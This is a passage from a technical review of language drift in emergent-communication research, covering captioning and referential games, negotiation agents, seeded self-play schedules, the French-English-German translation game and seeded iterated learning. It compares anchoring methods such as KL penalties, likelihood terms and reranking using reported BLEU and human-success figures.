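With full captions, the game made almost no difference to quality. The sender trained on both losses scored 0.195 on BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 1), the same as a sender trained only on captions. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with several human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases, it scored 0.590, compared with 0.594 for the caption-only sender. Its captions averaged 13.93 words, compared with 12.85 for the caption-only sender.

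Havrylov and Titov had hoped the game would improve captioning when human captions were scarce, and one NIPS reviewer called the outcome a negative result. The result is mildly encouraging for anchoring, because the sender received a game reward and its captions stayed as close to human ones as before. But the paper doesn't report how often this pair succeeded in the game. The captions would also have stayed the same if the reward had little influence on the sender, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the captioning loss kept them close to human ones.

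*Cooperative image captioning* (Vered, Oren and colleagues, 2019) later plotted the kind of curve the reviewer had asked for. The team also used 127 distractors in training, and combined the receiver's loss with a reward for similarity to the human captions of the same photograph, measured by CIDEr. Unlike a likelihood term, this anchor scores captions that the sender writes, so a sender can do well by writing one good caption and never producing other good ones. Across a range of weightings of the two terms, senders that scored higher in the game wrote less natural captions.

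Joint training gave a much better trade-off than training against a frozen receiver, at least when the receiver was a machine. At equal CIDEr, the jointly trained receiver ranked the right photograph in the top ten of 5,000 in 86.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for the earlier method with a frozen receiver. A better gradient estimator accounted for some of this gain, but joint training with ordinary REINFORCE still reached 80.5%.

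Most of the machine receiver's gain brought no measurable benefit to people. When people chose between two similar photographs, they were right 75% of the time with captions from the best jointly trained sender, 72% with captions from the frozen-receiver method, 69% with captions from another jointly trained sender, and 85% with human captions. With 300 photographs, a difference of three points could easily be chance.

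### Both anchors in one game

The 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues tested a KL penalty, a loss on human captions and a third method in the same game. The game used 10,000 clip-art scenes, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions each. The sender had to distinguish a target scene from one distractor. The test used 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs, whose scenes were more alike.

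The researchers first measured how well people did with the existing captions. On difficult pairs, a human receiver given a random caption of the target chose correctly 81% of the time. This rose to 97% when a person who could see both scenes picked the caption. A sender could therefore improve a lot by choosing more useful things to mention, without inventing any language.

Reward fine-tuning started from a pretrained captioning model and updated its parameters to increase the game reward, either without a KL penalty or with one of weight 0.1 towards the pretrained model. Joint training trained the model on captioning and the game at the same time, adding the loss on human captions, weighted by 0.1 or 1, to the game loss.

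The third method, reranking, froze the pretrained captioner and used it to generate 20 candidate captions of the target. The reward was used to train only a small network that picked one of them. In the product version, this network scored how well each candidate's words suited the pair of scenes. In the noisy-channel version, it learned to predict how a receiver would respond to each candidate, then multiplied the predicted probability of a correct choice by the captioner's probability for the caption.

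The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each sender. They mixed captions from several senders in each session to stop people from learning one sender's habits. Gupta and colleagues took a similar precaution in their human tests, explaining that a person who plays repeatedly with the same sender could learn that it calls cats "onions".

The table gives success rates on difficult pairs. The product reranker shown is the version without an extra factor for the captioner's probability.

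| Sender | Machine receiver trained with it | People | People, after training with a fixed receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner with no reward training | 77% | 78% | – |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | 82% | 62% | – |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 75% |
| Joint training, caption weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 68% |
| Joint training, caption weight 1 | 90% | 69% | – |
| Reranking, product | 92% | 81% | 86% |
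| Reranking, noisy channel | 83% | 86% | 87% |

Every sender whose captioning parameters were trained on the reward did worse with people than the captioner with no reward training. Unrestricted fine-tuning lost 16 points, and the KL penalty recovered 7 of them. Joint training with human captions scored 7 to 9 points above unrestricted fine-tuning. The two anchors therefore differ by at most two points, which is well within sampling error for 400 judgements, so the study gives no reason to prefer either for human understanding.

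Under the KL penalty, the machine receiver succeeded 79% of the time, barely more than with the original captioner. With human captions it succeeded at least 90% of the time, but people did no better, so the gap between machine and human grew from 10 points to more than 20. The penalty limited both drift and improvement at the game, while the caption loss let the pair get much better at the game, largely through conventions that people didn't share.

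In a side experiment, Gupta and colleagues also compared the two anchors in an image game, using their method for training populations of senders and receivers. When they replaced supervised updates on human captions with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, the machines communicated with each other about as successfully. They didn't include human receivers in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the anchors preserved meaning equally well.

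Fluency did not predict these results well. The average NLL of the messages was about 9 for the captioner and 442 after unrestricted fine-tuning. It was 11.8 with the KL penalty, 18.1 with a caption weight of 0.1, and 10.7 with a caption weight of 1. For one scene, the sender with a caption weight of 0.1 wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", while the sender with a weight of 1 wrote "mike is sitting on the ground". Overall, people understood these two senders about equally well.

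Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that each of their anchors limited both structural and semantic drift. One of their measures doesn't fit this conclusion. Raising the caption weight from 0.1 to 1 made the English more regular but lowered the share of content words that also appeared in the human captions of the scene, from 0.78 to 0.63.

The formulas for a likelihood term suggest why a weight of 0.1 allowed so much change. In this game a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A human caption too vague to help the receiver therefore earns 0 on average, one less than a caption that always works. At a weight of 0.1, the best policy for a fixed receiver is guaranteed to keep only one eleventh of the vague caption's human probability, compared with half at a weight of 1. Some of that loss is desirable because the game should discourage vague captions, but the likelihood term doesn't distinguish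 a caption that is informative in English from one that works because of a private convention.

The comparison with reranking tests more than anchoring, because the rerankers saw both scenes and the fine-tuned captioners saw only the target. The captioners were given one image because their pretraining had taught them to process one at a time. A fine-tuned sender could therefore learn what usually distinguishes scenes, but not what distinguished a particular target from its distractor. Some of the rerankers' advantage with people may have come from seeing the distractor. Even so, people achieved 86% with the noisy-channel reranker, close to the 87% they achieved with human captions that a simple rule had chosen for sharing few words with the distractor's captions. That reranker was also the only sender in the table whose improvement over the captioner was statistically significant when it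 trained jointly with its receiver.

### Fixing the receiver

In a second set of runs, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the jointly trained receiver with a fixed one trained on human captions chosen by the same simple rule.

Fixing the receiver raised the KL-penalised sender's score with people from 69% to 75% and the product reranker's from 81% to 86%. The noisy-channel reranker's score hardly changed, and the score of the sender trained with a caption weight of 0.1 fell from 71% to 68%, which may be due to chance. Even with a fixed receiver and a KL penalty, the fine-tuned captioner scored below the 78% it had reached before reward training.

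The fixed receiver was also a less reliable measure of senders that had trained against it, since a sender can learn to exploit a receiver's quirks even when the receiver doesn't change. For senders trained with other receivers, its success rate predicted human success well. With the sender trained jointly at a caption weight of 0.1, the fixed receiver and people both scored 71%. With the same kind of sender trained against the fixed receiver, the receiver scored 80% and people scored 68%.

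A much better fixed receiver can be enough by itself to keep captions understandable to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner to help a frozen copy of CLIP find a photograph among 99 others. CLIP is a model that matches images to text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The reward training used no human captions or KL penalty, but it did use a very low learning rate. When people had to pick the target from ten similar photographs, they succeeded 36.2% of the time with captions from before this training, 47.6% with captions from after it, and 42.8% with captions written by people.

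After reward training, the captioner's BLEU against the human web captions fell from 7.3 to 3.9, which is usually taken as a sign of language drift. Many of those captions, such as "digital art selected for the #", made little sense away from their web pages. On COCO, where people had written captions to describe the photographs, BLEU fell only from 32.6 to 32.3. The captioner also wrote more about colours and visible objects. People found the change in its language helpful, and a likelihood term on the web captions would have worked against it.

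*Know your audience* (2022) also froze its receivers, citing the risk of private conventions, while it trained a sender to write captions that one receiver would understand and another wouldn't. Pretraining doesn't remove that risk when both sides can adapt. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) trained a pretrained sender and a receiver built on a language model of 2.8 billion parameters to play with 1,250 images at a time. The captions reached a BLEU score of 31.2. When the receiver used a language model of 355 million parameters instead, BLEU fell to 0.6 and the captions would have been gibberish to people, but the receiver still ranked the right image in its top ten in 80% of games.

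The difficulty of the game also mattered. With only 15 images to choose from, BLEU was 3.4 and the captions named little except colours, which were often enough to identify the target. With more distractors, the sender had to describe more of the picture. This can preserve parts of English that an easy game would make useless, but it did not prevent the gibberish.

### Drift with a frozen captioner

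Reranking limits drift more strictly than a penalty does. If the captioner gives a caption probability p(m), the caption appears among 20 samples with probability at most 20 · p(m), so a reranker can't choose it more often than that. A string such as "camping camping camping" therefore stays rare if the captioner very rarely produces it. The model-first KL from the reranker to the captioner is at most log 20, or about 3.0, however large the reward, and there is no weight to tune.

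A factor of 20 still allows a private code, because a choice among 20 captions can convey up to 4.3 bits and a receiver needs only one bit to choose between two pictures. The product reranker succeeded 92% of the time with its own receiver and 81% with people. It sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". The captioner occasionally makes such mistakes by itself, and a reranker can make them more frequent by picking them whenever the receiver responds well.

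The noisy-channel reranker had no such gap: its own receiver scored 83% and people scored 86%. This is probably because the reranker matches the caption to each scene separately, much as a person would, while the product version can learn any association between a caption and a pair of scenes.

Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the captioner's mistakes by having the product reranker choose among human captions, the setting that produced "Mike has a hat". People still did better than the machine receiver when the sender learned only which caption to pick. When the reward also changed how the sender processed images, the machine did slightly better than people, at 92% against 90%. It did much better only when the receiver's image processing could change too. People had written every caption, so neither a likelihood term nor a KL penalty on single captions would have flagged any of them.

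Reranking also depends on the captioner writing something useful within 20 attempts. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the task. Reranking can only choose among the frozen model's samples, which keeps gibberish rare but also excludes most good messages that the model would almost never write.

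## Seeded self-play: alternating human examples with game reward

Seeded self-play trains a pair of models on human examples, has them play a game for reward, and usually returns to the examples at intervals. Researchers have used it to test when during training the examples help most. The best results came from using all the examples before the game started and then revisiting them throughout the game. Even so, models that trained on the same examples ended up with different languages.

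### Alternation in the negotiation agents

Lewis and colleagues used alternation in an early project that trained models to negotiate. They collected 5,808 human conversations for a bargaining task in which the items were worth 10 points in total to each person. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then had it bargain for reward against a frozen imitator. After every four reward updates, they gave it one supervised update on 16 human examples. The supervised learning rate was five times the reward learning rate, so this is roughly the same as adding the supervised loss to the reward loss with a weight of 1.25.

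Against the imitator, the reward-trained negotiator averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people it averaged only 4.3, less than the 4.7 of a model with no reward training. Its deals with people were worth slightly more than that model's (6.4 points compared with 6.2), but it reached a deal in 67.3% of conversations, compared with 76.5%. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and training against the frozen imitator hadn't prepared the model for that.

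The model's language stayed close to human language. Its perplexity on human messages rose slightly. Lewis and colleagues also had the model rank 2,083 human messages, and the average rank of the message a person had actually sent improved slightly, from 521.8 to 517.6. They don't report a run without the supervised updates, so the frozen partner or the short training (4,086 simulated conversations) may partly explain these results.

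The model still came to use some phrases differently. One version of the negotiator also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. It often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model predicted "I agree" would get its offer accepted, because in the human conversations the phrase usually came near the end and partners rarely bargained further.

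### The seed as a constraint

The name comes from *Seeded self-play for language learning*, by Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019). They train a sender and a receiver to imitate a small set of examples, called the seed, and then let them play the game together. A schedule alternates between play and imitation so that the pair learns the game while keeping perfect accuracy on the seed.

The same five researchers renamed the method supervised self-play in a 2020 paper (Lowe et al.) but kept the abbreviation S2P. The new name covers any algorithm that combines game updates with supervised updates on expert examples.

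With ten objects and ten words, the game rewards all 3,628,800 codes that give each object its own word. Human examples for four of the objects leave a million possible codes, because each of the other six objects could have any of the ten words. The game also requires different objects to have different words, so only 720 codes both fit the examples and earn the reward. Only one of those 720 is the human language, and identifying it takes nine examples, even with the game reward.

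### Twenty examples of a new language

The 2019 paper tested whether seeding reduces the number of examples a receiver needs to learn a new language. A sender described an object's properties and a receiver reconstructed the object. A hand-coded language, with one word for each value of each property, stood in for human language.

The paper combined seeding with meta-learning, in which a receiver practises on many different languages so that it can learn a new one quickly. A receiver that started from random parameters needed 150 examples of a new language to exceed 95% accuracy. One that had practised on hand-coded languages needed 60, and one that had practised with pairs trained by seeded self-play needed 20. A receiver that practised on only five languages became worse at new ones as its training continued.

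The drop from 60 to 20 is hard to interpret. The seed and test examples came from the same speaker, so the seeded pairs already used something close to the test language, while the hand-coded languages had no such connection. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 20 examples include the seed. Gupta and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

### Six schedules

The 2020 paper compared six ways of ordering the updates:

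| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | The pair plays until its success levels off, then trains on human examples |
| Supervision first | The pair trains on human examples until it stops improving, then only plays |
| Random mixing | Each step is a supervised update with a fixed probability, and otherwise a game update |
| Fixed alternation | After initial supervised training, blocks of game updates and supervised updates take turns |
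| Alternation, frozen sender | As above, but the sender stops changing after its initial training |
| Alternation, random freezing | As in fixed alternation, but the sender freezes at random, about half the time |

Random mixing comes from a 2016 noun-labelling experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues. They took the idea from AlphaGo, which learned both from human games and from playing itself. The labelling task made the sender's language easier to interpret and more varied. The sender used 88 of its 100 symbols, compared with 38 when it only played the game.

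Lowe and colleagues credit the idea of freezing the sender to the work on negotiation agents, but in that work the frozen agent was the partner, and the agent in training could still change how it wrote. With a frozen sender, the messages can't drift, and only the receiver learns from the game.

The schedules were tested in two games. In the first, each object had six properties with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects. The sender described an object in six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the receiver had to reconstruct the object. The target language again had one word per value. Each schedule was scored by the number of examples the receiver needed to reach 95% accuracy on new objects.

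As a yardstick, Lowe and colleagues calculate that an ideal learner could work out all 60 words from 14 hand-picked examples. Nine objects with no values in common sort the words into ten groups of six, and they allow five more objects for matching words to values within the groups. Five seems too few, because each object can match at most six words and 50 need matching. The method therefore takes at least 18 examples in total.

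The second game used photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, another captioned collection. The receiver had to find the target among nine distractors, so a random guess would succeed 10% of the time. Messages could be up to 15 words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100 words. The researchers dropped any caption with more than 30% of its words outside that vocabulary. They measured how often the receiver chose the right photograph when given a human caption.

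Both measures test only the receiver, so they measure how well a model understands human language after playing. They provide only indirect evidence about whether a sender's writing drifts.

### Supervision first, and then repeatedly

Lowe and colleagues varied how they split the human examples between early training and a final round of supervised training. Using every example at the start worked best in both games. The pair needed the fewest examples in the object game and reached the highest accuracy in the photograph game, where the total was fixed at 10,000 examples.

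This went against common practice in research on languages that models invent. Lowe (2020), in *Learning and evaluating neural network models for human-machine communication*, describes an "unwritten consensus" that researchers would let models develop increasingly complex languages of their own, then fine-tune the models on human language at the end. Lowe shared that view when work on the 2020 paper began.

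But supervised training at the start wasn't enough. In the photograph game, pairs that trained on human captions and then only played did much worse than pairs on the other schedules. Under fixed alternation, accuracy on human captions usually fell after each block of game updates, then rose above its earlier level in the next supervised block. Lowe and colleagues conclude that self-play acts as a regulariser. It moves the pair away from the examples for a while, but over many rounds the language comes closer to satisfying both constraints.

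The remaining schedules differed little. Freezing the sender helped slightly, probably because it reduced drift during each block of play, but the researchers doubt that the same ranking would hold in other tasks. Lu and colleagues later ran S2P as a single weighted loss. Models trained this way assigned higher probability to human text than those trained with seeded iterated learning, but the method could collapse late in training.

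*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) reports broadly similar conclusions, but its agents did well without a special schedule. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the agents practised alone after each interaction with a simulated speaker of the target language, which is already a form of alternation.

They also found that an agent that had only ever listened to the simulated speaker could learn to speak the language through self-play, practising both roles by itself. This worked almost perfectly for objects with three properties. With descriptions of real-world concepts, where the speaker mentioned only the most distinctive attributes, one such agent succeeded only about half the time.

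### Why the order matters

Lowe and colleagues give three explanations for their result. One is that inventing a language is hard. If the sender's messages carry no information, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Human examples let the pair avoid this by giving them a language that already works.

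Another is that invented languages differ from human ones, so learning one is poor preparation for learning the other. A small seed may not bring the agents' language close enough to the human one. In the object game, S2P beat supervised learning alone only when the seed contained at least 17 examples. If the researchers drew the objects at random, 17 examples would cover about 50 of the 60 words.

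The last explanation is that later supervised training can break a language that works. Lowe and colleagues showed this in a game with ten words and one property that had ten possible values. Pairs that started with self-play reliably solved the game. Supervised training on some of the words then corrected those words but left the others unchanged, so several words ended up with the same meaning and the pairs could no longer solve the game.

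If self-play comes first and training on human examples then corrects four words of its random code, each of the six unchanged words has a 40% chance of sharing a meaning with a corrected word, so an average of 2.4 will. If the human examples come first, self-play starts from the four correct words and gives the rest distinct meanings, although these may not be the human ones.

Lowe and colleagues constructed an ideal case for self-play to separate this problem from the second explanation. They generated 50 languages with exactly the same structure as the target but different assignments of words to values. A receiver that learned first from speakers of all 50 languages and then from examples of the target needed three times as many examples as one that learned first from 50 pairs trained by S2P. Such a result is likely when one model imitates 50 speakers who use the same words for different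 things, because averaging their usage removes most of the information about any single word.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning than about invented languages in general. Lowe and colleagues note that a better learner could infer the shared rule of one word per value, then use the examples to learn which word goes with which value. Meta-learning attempts something similar. In the 2019 paper, practice on hand-coded languages reduced the number of examples needed from 150 to 60.

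### One seed, many languages

Any seed of human examples leaves room for agents to disagree. Lowe and colleagues' fifty agents shared 10,000 examples but still disagreed about many photographs. When the researchers paired senders and receivers from different runs, success varied, and agents did slightly better with their own partners.

In the ten-word example, all 720 remaining codes fit the four human examples perfectly and earn the same reward, so neither part of the objective favours the human code. A more complex environment leaves more possible codes. The 2019 method tried to maintain perfect accuracy on the seed, but such accuracy is therefore only weak evidence about the rest of the language.

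### Training a population

Lowe and colleagues' remedy, called population-based S2P, is to train many agents with S2P from different starting points and then train one student to imitate them all. Where the agents have settled on different private habits, the student learns to match an average in which no single habit dominates.

In the photograph game, fixed alternation beat supervised learning alone with seeds of both 1,000 and 10,000 captions. The student distilled from 50 agents beat fixed alternation by a margin the paper calls significant and plots, but doesn't state as a number. Letting all 50 agents vote on each answer worked considerably better than using the student, but it requires running 50 models.

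Averaging can't supply information that the seed lacks. A student that imitated all 720 codes equally would be equally likely to use any of the remaining words for each of the six unknown objects. Agreement within a population can also be misleading. Students from both seed sizes did well with unfamiliar agents from their own population, but the student from the larger seed did much better with human captions.

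The 2021 study by Gupta and colleagues puts numbers on the gain from populations. Its argument is that agents in a fixed population gradually lose their initial differences and converge on shared private conventions. The study therefore builds the population up over time:

1. A sender and a receiver train on human examples and become the first members.
2. A separate receiver trains to adapt quickly to every sender in the population.
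3. A copy of the newest sender plays with that receiver for reward, trains on the human examples again, and joins the population. The same steps, with the roles reversed, produce new receivers.

The comparison used 5,000 human examples in each of two games. In one, the sender captioned photographs in English. In the other, it described English sentences in German, and the receiver had to pick the right sentence from 15 similar ones. The table gives BLEU scores for the senders' messages.

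| Training | English captions | German descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| S2P, one pair | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Meta-learning, fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with periodic resets | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

Meta-learning with a fixed population scored slightly below a single S2P pair, so a population didn't help by itself. Much of the gain over S2P also didn't require a growing population. In the caption game, 2.3 of the 3.2 points gained came from the reset method, which periodically returns some agents to their supervised starting point and is itself a form of anchoring. In the German game, changing how the supervised model chose its words, with no further training, raised its score from 20.8 to 24.6. The growing population's final agents also had an extra round of training on human examples before the test, which may have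 improved their scores.

The stronger evidence comes from pairing agents that had never trained together. Gupta and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times and matched senders from each run with receivers from the others. Success barely fell for agents trained in a growing population, but agents from fixed populations did much worse with unfamiliar partners. The five runs could still have produced the same conventions, which would explain the agreement, but agents from the growing population also did best when they played with people.

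## The translation game: fluent English that loses its meaning

In their translation game, Lee and colleagues could compare every message with a human English sentence. They found that rewarding a model for writing probable English can restore much of its grammar but do little to restore its nouns and verbs. Adding a second reward for messages that matched a photograph recovered some of the lost meaning.

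### The game and its data

The sender translates a French sentence into English, and the receiver translates that English into German without seeing the French. The receiver trains in the ordinary supervised way, by learning to predict the human German sentence from the sender's message. The sender trains with REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the receiver gives to the same German sentence:

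R = log p_B(German | message)

Here p_B is the receiver. A message that makes the correct German translation slightly more probable gets a slightly higher reward, even if the receiver would still translate it incorrectly.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reward to reasoning models, with the reasoning text in place of the English and a reference answer in place of the German. The gradient of this reward has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that makes the answer more probable, and the other is supervised training on the answer. In the translation game, these two parts train two separate models. Neither part provides a target for the intermediate text. In the paper's experiments, the reasoning became shorter at first in every setting, and it stayed very short for long answers that no program could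 check.

Both translators first learned from IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. The game then used Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. *Multi30K* (2016) describes how professional translators translated the original English captions into German, and *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017) presents the French translations. Each English message in the game therefore has a matching human caption, the source of both the French and the German. Lee and colleagues did not use these English captions for training during the game, only to measure drift.

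The sender scored 34.05 BLEU on talks but only 27.18 on captions, and the German from the two-step translation scored 16.30. The change from talks to captions therefore gave the models something useful to learn, and some change in the sender's English could have been an improvement.

### The reward on its own

Training both models on the German alone raised German BLEU from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered English BLEU from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the German gain didn't require any change in the English, since German BLEU still reached 22.37 when the researchers froze the sender and trained only the receiver. Letting the sender change raised German BLEU by about 2 more points and lowered English BLEU by almost 15.

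How much the English degrades depends partly on the training method. When Lu and colleagues reran the game with the Gumbel straight-through estimator and a similar cap on message length, English BLEU fell by only 6 points, from 29.39 to 23.41.

The sender's messages became repetitive, but its vocabulary grew. The average number of different tokens per caption fell from 12.0 before the game to 9.2 afterwards, while the number across the whole development set rose from 2,867 to 3,197. The sender used the most common English words much less than people do. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because those words do little to distinguish one sentence from another.

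### A language model in the reward

To bring back the English, Lee and colleagues added the log-probability of the message under a frozen language model:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β log p_LM(message)

They tried language models trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText103), on two collections of photo captions, and on all three corpora together. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs, with and without the image reward described below.

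| Language model's training text | English | German | English, with image reward | German, with image reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12.38 | 24.51 | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 27.60 | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The language-model reward recovered 9 to 13 of the lost points. Training the language model on text that resembled the game's captions helped more than training it on more text. Scoring each word separately worked less well than scoring the whole message, perhaps because the sender then focused on the frequent language-model reward and neglected the German translation.

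The German translations improved too. In Havrylov and Titov's photograph game, by contrast, success fell sharply under a penalty that pushed messages towards English. One likely reason is that the receiver in the translation game had learned to translate real English, so it could make better use of messages close to real English. A model trained directly from French to German, with no English in between, scored 30.73.

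Averaged over the messages the sender writes, the added reward is

E_q[log p(m)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

where q is the sender and p the language model. This is the model-to-reference KL penalty without its entropy term, so on its own it favours always writing the single most probable sentence. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, describe the same problem in fine-tuning a model that writes melodies.

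A model's most probable output is often bad text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched exhaustively for the most probable outputs of several models. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences given to a Chinese-English translation model and for 70.7% of prompts given to the language model LLaMA-7B.

They argue that this can happen even to a perfectly trained model, because the probability of good text is spread over many alternatives. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. A bad output that turns up once in a trillion samples is still far more probable than any one of them. Sampling from the model would almost never produce the bad output, but training on log p alone would lead to it.

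In the translation game, the German reward works against such a collapse, since a receiver can't translate correctly if every message is the same. The language-model reward still pushed the sender toward a narrower vocabulary. The sender used only 2,438 different tokens, fewer than before the game, and overused the most common ones. It also ended captions with stray quotation marks, which are common in many language-modelling corpora but rare in Multi30k.

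Restoring the entropy term made the translations worse when Lu and colleagues tested it in the same game. With a full KL penalty towards a caption model, both the English and the German were worse than with no anchor, while the log-probability reward alone improved both. Lee and colleagues had already given their sender an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, and this would combine with the language model reward to make a KL penalty if the two had equal weight. The entropy here is the variety in the sender's translations of a single French sentence, and an accurate translator doesn't need much of it.

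### Why probable English can mean the wrong thing

The language model's score for a message doesn't depend on the French, so if two equally common inputs swapped messages, the average score would not change. The same is true of Havrylov and Titov's penalty.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a message about elephants comes out as "democracy is a political system". If the sender also wrote about elephants whenever the French was about democracy, the receiver could learn the swap and still produce perfect German.

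Methods for translating between kinds of images have the same problem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) explains that a method that only matches the distribution of its outputs to a target distribution can't determine which output belongs to which input. When given a handwritten 7 to rotate, such a method sometimes produces a different digit.

The real senders didn't go as far as the invented one. They started with mostly correct English, and an English BLEU above 21 means that many of their words still matched the human captions. The damage was mainly to particular kinds of word. Lee and colleagues took held-out talks and measured how often the sender produced a word of a given kind when the human translation contained it:

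| Reward | "to" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% | 26% |
| German and language model | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| German, language model and image | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% | 29% |

The language model more than doubled the figure for "to" and raised the figure for determiners such as "the". The figures for nouns and verbs hardly changed, and the figure for adjectives fell by a third. The measure counts synonyms as misses, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher in every row.

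One French caption described an old man in a black jacket. The sender trained with the language model wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German translation also left out the colour. The information was lost, not carried by a private code between the two models. Private meanings, like "punk" for "child", also survived under the language-model reward, though Lee and colleagues saw fewer of them.

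The NLL of the messages didn't reveal any of this. Senders trained with the language model alone had slightly lower NLL than those that also had the image reward, although their English was further from the human captions. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) derives a general trade-off between accuracy and naturalness in translation, provided that the standard for naturalness doesn't depend on the source sentences. Low NLL isn't even reliable evidence of good style. In a small set of samples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text with an unusual use of the word "carrot" had the highest.

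### Matching messages to photographs

The image reward adds a term that does depend on what the French sentence means:

β_G log p_G(photograph | message)

The probability comes from a frozen ranking model, which scores how well a message fits the right photograph compared with others. Neither translator sees the photograph. Because each photograph is paired with one French sentence, a sender that wrote about democracy instead of elephants would lose reward. The ranking model acts as a second receiver that learned English from human captions and can't adapt to a private code.

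Adding this reward to the language model reward raised English BLEU by between 1.1 and 2.0 points. The best score was 26.24, close to the 27.18 measured before the game. Recall of nouns, verbs and adjectives also rose. With both rewards, the sender translated the caption above as "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and the German translation kept the colour. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in these runs.

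The BLEU gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Each average comes from three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.9 points. The paper reports that the gains are statistically significant, but its test compares sentences from one typical run of each method, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The more persuasive evidence is that English BLEU rose with all four language models and that recall improved most for verbs and adjectives, which the language model had failed to restore.

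Without a language model, the image reward improved the English only slightly, to a score of 14.20 from 12.38 with the German reward alone. A ranking model can recognise the right photograph from a list of suitable words in any order. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) shows this more clearly in ordinary captioning, using CLIP's score for the match between image and caption as the only reward. When the captions were used to retrieve their photographs, the right one ranked first 42.5% of the time, up from 21.8%. But BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2, and one caption of an airport ended in "terminal window motion position area motionn".

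The same study then added a grammar score from a classifier trained to tell human captions from scrambled copies. BLEU recovered to 16.9, and the right photograph still ranked first 35.8% of the time. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also found that rewards from CLIP-based models led to repeated words and broken grammar. Dessì and colleagues saw much milder changes with a frozen CLIP receiver, which may be partly due to their very low learning rate.

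The image reward also added new human data to the game. Its ranking model had trained on photographs and English captions from Flickr30k, the collection that Multi30k extends, so it had learned from people which English words go with which scenes. This kind of check needs a picture for every sentence and can only cover what the picture shows, so it would not work for most of a TED talk.

Human translations link words to meanings without any pictures. Lee and colleagues had pairs of sentences and their human translations from the talks, but used them only before the game began. A likelihood term on those pairs during the game would have penalised a sender for giving "child" a low probability where a human translator had written it. Lu and colleagues later added such a term to the same game.

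## Seeded iterated learning: students that imitate reward-trained teachers

In seeded iterated learning (SIL), a model repeatedly imitates a reward-trained copy of itself, without training on any more human text once the game begins. When Lu and colleagues tried this in the translation game, the German improved by 12.6 BLEU points and the English stayed as good as before. They took the idea from research on how human languages evolve. That research is also a reason for caution, because a long chain of imitation can replace the original language with whatever its learners are most inclined to produce.

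### How learners change a language

Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, simulated agents that learned a language from earlier agents' utterances and then produced utterances for later agents to learn from. The simulation did not reward successful communication. The language began without structure but became compositional, meaning that parts of an expression matched parts of its meaning.

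Kirby's later review, *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017), attributes this to each learner seeing only a sample of the language. Suppose a language has to describe five shapes in five colours, 25 objects in all. If every object has its own unrelated name, a learner who sees ten objects has to guess the other fifteen names, and the next learner inherits the guesses. If the language has one word for each colour and one for each shape, five well-chosen objects show all ten words. The limited sample, or bottleneck, therefore favours regular patterns over arbitrary ones. Up to a limit, structure appears faster when learners see less of the language.

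Irregular forms can survive if they are common enough for every learner to encounter them. In the 2001 simulation, stable irregularities appeared when some meanings came up more often than others and speakers preferred short strings.

Neural networks that invent their own language show a similar effect. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) compared pairs of agents that trained continuously with pairs in which one or both agents restarted from scratch each generation. All the pairs learned to play the game almost perfectly, but those that never restarted had the least structured languages.

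Lu and colleagues relied on the same filtering effect, but they could not simply restart their agents because they wanted to keep an existing language.

### The training cycle

SIL begins with a sender and a receiver that have learned from human examples. These are the first students. Each round then has five steps:

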